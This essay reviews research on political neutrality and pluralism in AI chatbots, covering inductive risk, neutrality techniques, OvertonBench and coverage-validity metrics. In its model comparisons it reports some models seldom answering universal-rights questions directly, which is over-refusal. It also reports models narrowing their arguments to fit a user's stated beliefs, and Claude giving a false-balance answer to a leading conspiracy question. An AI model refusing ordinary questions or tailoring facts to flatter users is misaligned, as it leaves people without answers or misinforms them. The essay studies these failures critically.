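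In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask Claude to be factually accurate on politically sensitive topics and to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". They want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and they want that judgment to be correct, which rules out winning trust by being vague about who won an election. They also admit that their approach to ethics "is not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

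These rules counter the charge that AI companies want their models to treat all claims alike. But they are statements of intent, and the constitution says Claude may not always live up to them. Someone must also judge where "consensus" or "scientific support" exists in order to apply a rule that depends on them.

### Who decides what is settled

Official sources are an imperfect guide to which views deserve equal treatment, because officials can change their position without new findings. For years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025, the CDC changed the page to say that this "is not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a note attributing the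 decision to keep it to an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself.

A model that always followed the CDC would have changed its answer that day, although no new study had found a link. Keeping the old answer would have meant contradicting the government's main public health agency. Under US purchasing rules, an official could cite the new page as proof that the information is contradictory and that the model must therefore acknowledge uncertainty.

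The revised page relied on a demanding standard of proof. No study can completely rule out a small or rare effect, so by that standard nobody could rule out vaccines or mobile phones as a cause of any other condition either. Anyone who asks for certainty about vaccines but accepts ordinary evidence elsewhere is applying a double standard.

How much proof is enough depends partly on values, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

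It can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the cost of asserting it if it is false, and W the cost of withholding it if it is true. The expected cost of asserting the claim is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of withholding it is pW. Asserting it is the better choice when

p > F / (F + W).

If asserting a false claim is nine times as bad as withholding a true one, the threshold for asserting a claim is 90% confidence. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%.

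Two people can therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether a model should state a claim outright. Suppose a claim is 85% likely to be true. Someone who thinks asserting a false claim is four times as bad as withholding a true one has a threshold of 80% and would assert it. Someone who thinks it is nine times as bad has a threshold of 90% and would not. A developer makes this kind of choice for all its users when it decides how cautious its model should be.

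But the choice matters much less when the evidence is overwhelming. If a claim is 99.9% likely to be true, withholding it makes sense only to someone who thinks asserting a false claim is more than 999 times as bad as withholding a true one. With vaccines, withholding can also do serious harm, because parents left in doubt may not protect their children against measles. People with very different values should be able to agree that such a claim is settled, provided they roughly agree on how strong the evidence is.

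The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probabilities and leave the decision to whoever bears the consequences. This suits a chatbot, which can say how strong the evidence is and where it comes from when a plain yes or no would be too crude. Rudner had already partly answered this by arguing that a person who reports a probability has accepted a claim about what the probability is, which still requires judging the evidence.

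This is a problem for scholars who deny that any neutral standpoint exists. If every judgment comes from some position, so does the judgment that vaccines don't cause autism, and a sceptic can dismiss it as the view of the medical establishment. OpenAI has said that it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", but its models still have to judge what is true when they answer questions about vaccines.

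The best reply is that a claim can be reliable even if its author isn't neutral. A political journalist writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2013) calls a judgment more objective the less a person's hopes and fears shape it. He recalls choosing interviewees who would confirm his hope that a Democrat was winning, and says that editors, fact-checkers and second drafts can correct for such habits. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argues that scientific objectivity comes from a community in which people with different assumptions can criticise one another's work and have to respond to the criticism. Donna Haraway, whose essay *Situated Knowledges* (1988) helped establish the idea that all knowledge comes from a particular position, also rejected the conclusion that every position is equally good.

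This explains why the evidence on the 2020 election is so strong. Barr and the official who oversaw Georgia's count were Republicans, and judges whom Trump had appointed rejected some of his claims. These people weren't neutral. They had reasons to want a different result, but they did not find one. Positionality is compatible with this and even suggests testing a claim by asking whether people with opposing standpoints and access to the evidence have tried to refute it.

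Expert agreement can be wrong, especially when the experts have not had to face their critics. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A chatbot that followed the professional consensus in 1970 would have told gay users that they were ill and treated the activists who disagreed as a fringe. On Longino's account, that consensus deserved less trust than it seemed to, because psychiatrists had largely shut out the people it described. A model can allow for this by explaining who has tested a claim and how, so that users don't have to judge it by an agency's name alone.

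## Approximate neutrality and pluralism as alternatives

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Each provides some of neutrality's benefits but has drawbacks. Four apply to a single answer, three to a model's behaviour across all its users, and one to the full range of available AI systems. The table shows how each would apply to the question "Should the government pass stricter gun laws?"

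| Level | Technique | What the user gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Single answer | Avoidance | Related information, such as the checks that federal law requires of gun dealers | The reply may frustrate the user, and describing current law can look like support for it |
| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable positions on gun laws | The answer is long, may create false balance, and requires a definition of "reasonable" |
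| Single answer | Output transparency | A one-sided answer with a label that states its bias | The answer can still sway people |
| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | The same answer in Texas as in Massachusetts | The model can't adapt to the user, and the shared answer may be biased |
| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's own politics | The model reinforces what the user already thinks |
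| Whole system | System transparency | Documentation of how the model leans on guns and other issues | The lean remains |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | A choice of chatbots with different views on guns | Chatbots contradict one another, and some may spread misinformation |

Fisher and colleagues rate the techniques on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (how much control the user has). None does well on all five, though uniform neutrality falls short only on user agency. They define fairness as impartial treatment of all viewpoints and use it to judge how close a technique comes to true neutrality. Yet they rate output transparency, reflective neutrality and system transparency as failing on fairness, so it is odd to call these three approximations of neutrality. Under reflective neutrality, for example, a chatbot that tells gun owners that gun control is useless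 and tells everyone else that it saves lives takes a side in every conversation. The two kinds of transparency use labels and documentation to be honest about bias, which may be worth doing for its own sake.

Refusal is neutral only if the model applies it evenly. A model that will argue for gun control but refuses to argue against it is biased. Refusals are also often easy to overcome. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the US think tank Brookings, tested seven chatbots with two political quizzes. Most answered every question after one or two reminders to choose an option, and only Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused.

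Some models already tend towards reflective neutrality without being instructed to. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with the range of claims people made on the same questions. The answers covered less of that range when the user had revealed a belief. A user who mentions owning a gun may therefore get fewer arguments for gun control than one who doesn't.

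Fisher and colleagues define neutrality through diversity as a sufficiently high variance in the answers that different systems give. It relies on the idea, which they trace to the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, that good ideas win out in open competition. But this variance doesn't depend on how many people use each system. Nine in ten users could rely on the same left-leaning model, and the market would still count as diverse if enough smaller systems disagreed with it.

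Chatbots from conservative brands don't always give conservative answers either. Brookings found that Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but scored left of centre on both quizzes. Gab's Arya scored on the far right of both, though its answers to 42.5% of the questions changed when the researchers repeated them. Arya also leaned left on many of the *Washington Post*'s questions.

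Fisher and colleagues offer a sample flowchart to help developers choose a technique for a single answer. If a user asks for the model's opinion on gun control, the flowchart leads to reasonable pluralism, because a few common positions cover most of the debate. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers for that, so the model should avoid the question or give partial information. If a user tells the model to argue for one side, it should do so and state the bias. If a user asks "Should we have slavery?", the model should answer directly.

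The flowchart works less well for questions of fact. It classes both climate change and conspiracy theories as topics with "contested or debated facts", and it recommends reasonable pluralism for good-faith questions about them. A developer who followed it literally would have the model present both sides on whether humans are warming the climate, which is false balance. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that this question is difficult to handle with fixed rules. As an alternative, they suggest training on the answers that users prefer, but that can favour the majority.

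### The political nutrition label

For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" modelled on food labels. It would show where a model falls between left and right on several dimensions, such as economic issues, social issues and attitudes to the establishment. It could also describe the training data and the make-up of the teams that built and tested the model. Each country and language would need its own label, because a model's bias can vary between them.

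A model's label would depend on the test used. Brookings found that Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, but the Pew Research Center's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". Two honest testers could therefore give the same model different labels. A breakdown by issue would reduce this problem, but someone would still have to choose the issues and questions.

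Fisher and colleagues leave open who should make those choices. A government could require the label, as the US government does for food, but a ruling party might add a line on how far the model supports the president. Independent organisations would be harder for politicians to control, but they have little money and couldn't compel companies to take part. Even an accurate label would do more to help people choose a model than to protect them while they use it, because a biased model can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias.

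### How four models behaved

Fisher and colleagues' questions about human rights and conspiracy theories, described earlier, were part of a wider test of their framework on four models, all since replaced. The test also included voting questions from official US websites, harmful requests and political questions. For each type of question the researchers decided how a model should respond, then measured how often it did:

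| Type of question | Desired response | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to vote | Direct answer | 89% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Universal rights | Direct answer | 65% | 8% | 65% | 21% |
| Harmful requests | Refusal | 100% | 93% | 70% | 17% |
| Political opinions | Several viewpoints | 99% | 98% | 92% | 69% |
| Conspiracy theories, in good faith | Several viewpoints | 82% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
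| Conspiracy theories, in bad faith | Refusal or avoidance | 0% | 18% | 0% | 76% |

Overall, GPT-4o most often answered as the researchers wanted. But Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their preferences were subjective, and GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own. Two people checked 15 answers of each type and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 75% of the time on average, but only 50% of the time on universal rights. Claude's apparent reluctance to endorse human rights therefore deserves less weight than the percentages suggest.

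GPT-4o scored 82% on good-faith questions about conspiracy theories, but the labels don't record whether its answers also said that the theories were false. The score is a success only if the answers did so. Otherwise, Fisher and colleagues were rewarding the both-sidesism they warn against.

Their published examples include two questions to Claude about the theory that Joe Biden, as vice president, had a Ukrainian prosecutor fired to protect his son. When asked where the theory came from, Claude said that journalists and investigators had repeatedly debunked it. When asked why the media refused to tell the truth about it, Claude said that investigations had reached "varying conclusions". GPT-4o labelled both answers as reasonable pluralism, although the first made clear how weak the theory was and the second was false balance.

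### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people with differing values. Models are usually trained towards the answer that raters like best on average, which treats disagreement among raters as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that this disagreement is information worth keeping and defines three ways for a model to reflect it.

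An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a list or in one combined reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Asked about gun laws, the model would describe the positions of people who want stricter laws, looser laws or something in between. This is close to what Fisher and colleagues call reasonable pluralism.

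A steerable model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request. The perspective need not be the user's own, as it would be under reflective neutrality, so a gun owner could ask for the best case for gun control. Developers have to decide which perspectives to allow, and a model asked for the perspective of "rural hunters" may produce a stereotype.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of Americans want stricter gun laws, about 60% of the model's answers would support them. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a person who asks for advice could still get a one-sided answer. Sorensen and colleagues found that training on human preferences tends to weaken this kind of pluralism. They measured the distance between models' answers and Americans' answers to survey questions, with zero meaning identical distributions.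 For one version of Llama 2, the distance rose from 0.37 before that training to 0.53 after.

### Measuring Overton pluralism

OvertonBench tests how many viewpoints a model's answers represent, according to the people who hold them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,208 Americans for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026) and used 60 questions about politics and personal values. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, rated how well eight models' answers represented their view, and voted on statements by other participants. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5.

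The score for a question is the number of viewpoints covered divided by the number found. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of the six viewpoints on gun control, for a score of 0.33. These were support for stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%). It covered six of nine viewpoints on the death penalty, for a score of 0.67. Its average over these two questions is 0.50.

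Across all 60 questions, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every group felt represented. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it raises the score to only 0.69. Although Meta had designed Llama 4 to express both sides of contentious issues, it did no better than Llama 3.3 on the 15 political questions.

But a score of 1 may not be a sensible target. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm sometimes split them into very small groups. On gay conversion therapy it found 13 viewpoints, and the published figures imply that 11 belonged to one person each. The basic score gives each of those people as much weight as a group of dozens. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a score that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, which raises o4-mini's gun control result from 0.33 to 0.66.

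The score can also rank a slanted answer that one side loves above a balanced answer that everyone finds incomplete. The other seven models scored zero on gun control because no group felt well represented, not even supporters of stricter laws. Maximum equal approval, the measure discussed earlier, could favour the balanced answer.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between pluralism and neutrality. They compared models' pluralism scores on the political questions with how slanted readers found the same models in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, and found a correlation of −0.41 between pluralism and perceived neutrality. Their figures do give that correlation, but they cover only seven models, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about a third of the time. The correlation also depends almost entirely on o4-mini, which was both the most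 pluralistic and the most slanted of the seven. Without that model, it is about +0.08.

So these data don't establish a trade-off, though they show that one model can score well on pluralism and badly on neutrality. There is also weak evidence of the reverse. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had a model predict how people would rate newer systems on the political questions, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked last of 11, although Google's models had done best on the three neutrality tests described earlier.

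### Deciding which views are reasonable

Covering many viewpoints isn't enough, because a model could raise its score by listing every position it can think of. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 70 works published in October, Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity. Let H be the set of views that people support or regard as defensible, and M the set of views in the model's answer. Then

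coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

where |M ∩ H| is the number of views that appear in both sets. Suppose people hold six views on gun control, and a model presents four positions, three of which match theirs. Its coverage is 3/6 = 0.50 and its validity is 3/4 = 0.75. If it instead lists ten positions, including all six, its coverage rises to 1 but its validity falls to 0.60.

Validity screens out views that nobody holds, but not false ones. Suppose researchers ask who won the 2020 US election and build H from what people believe. H would contain two views, that Joe Biden won and that fraud robbed Donald Trump of victory. A model whose answer is simply that Biden won scores 0.50 for coverage and 1 for validity. A model whose answer presents both claims as reasonable scores 1 on both measures. A developer who maximised these scores would train the model to give false balance.

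Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer has the same problem. An answer qualifies if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Election denial qualifies because many people agree with it, even though it fails the evidence test. They allow for restrictions from above, such as safety rules, but someone has to decide what those restrictions are.

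Pluralists have a good reply for clear cases, such as who won an election, that evidence can settle. Sorensen and colleagues intend Overton pluralism for questions without an established correct answer, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues likewise chose questions that factual knowledge alone could not resolve. On this view, the model should state the facts and use pluralism only for disputes about values.

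Many political questions, however, mix values and facts, so leaving out purely factual questions doesn't keep factual errors out of people's opinions. People who disagree about gun laws, for example, often disagree both about how much weight liberty deserves and about whether stricter laws would save lives. Similarly, to get full marks on OvertonBench's question about conversion therapy, a model would have to satisfy every group, whatever its members believed about whether the therapy works.

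Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each view has. This would be more honest than an unweighted list, but support and certainty can differ. On election denial, the model would need to say both that many people believe the claim and that the evidence is overwhelmingly against it. Koehler's experiments suggest that some readers would still overrate the weaker view, since comments from both sides misled participants who already knew how the experts had divided.

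Wu and Bodhwani propose separating what people believe from what a system should do about it. Researchers could record every view people hold, along with who proposed it, who judged it defensible and who disagreed. Developers would then decide openly which views to present. The range of defensible views may depend on whom researchers ask. Britain bans most handguns, for example, while only a minority of Americans want such a ban. Under their criteria, Wu and Bodhwani found no work that tested Overton pluralism separately by country or social group.

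Models already have limits on the political positions they will express, whether or not anyone has written them down. *POW* (2025) probed 28 models for the most extreme positions each would express on the Political Compass Test, and used these to map each model's Overton window. Publishing these limits and the reasons for them would let people challenge them.

The objection that every design choice carries values therefore applies to pluralism too, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that it may never be completely neutral. They argue that it is still fairer than giving a single answer. This argument is plausible for gun control, where a developer who decides that six positions are reasonable has less influence over users than one who picks a single position. It is less persuasive for positions the developer leaves out, because an answer that claims to cover all reasonable views implies that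 the missing ones are unreasonable.
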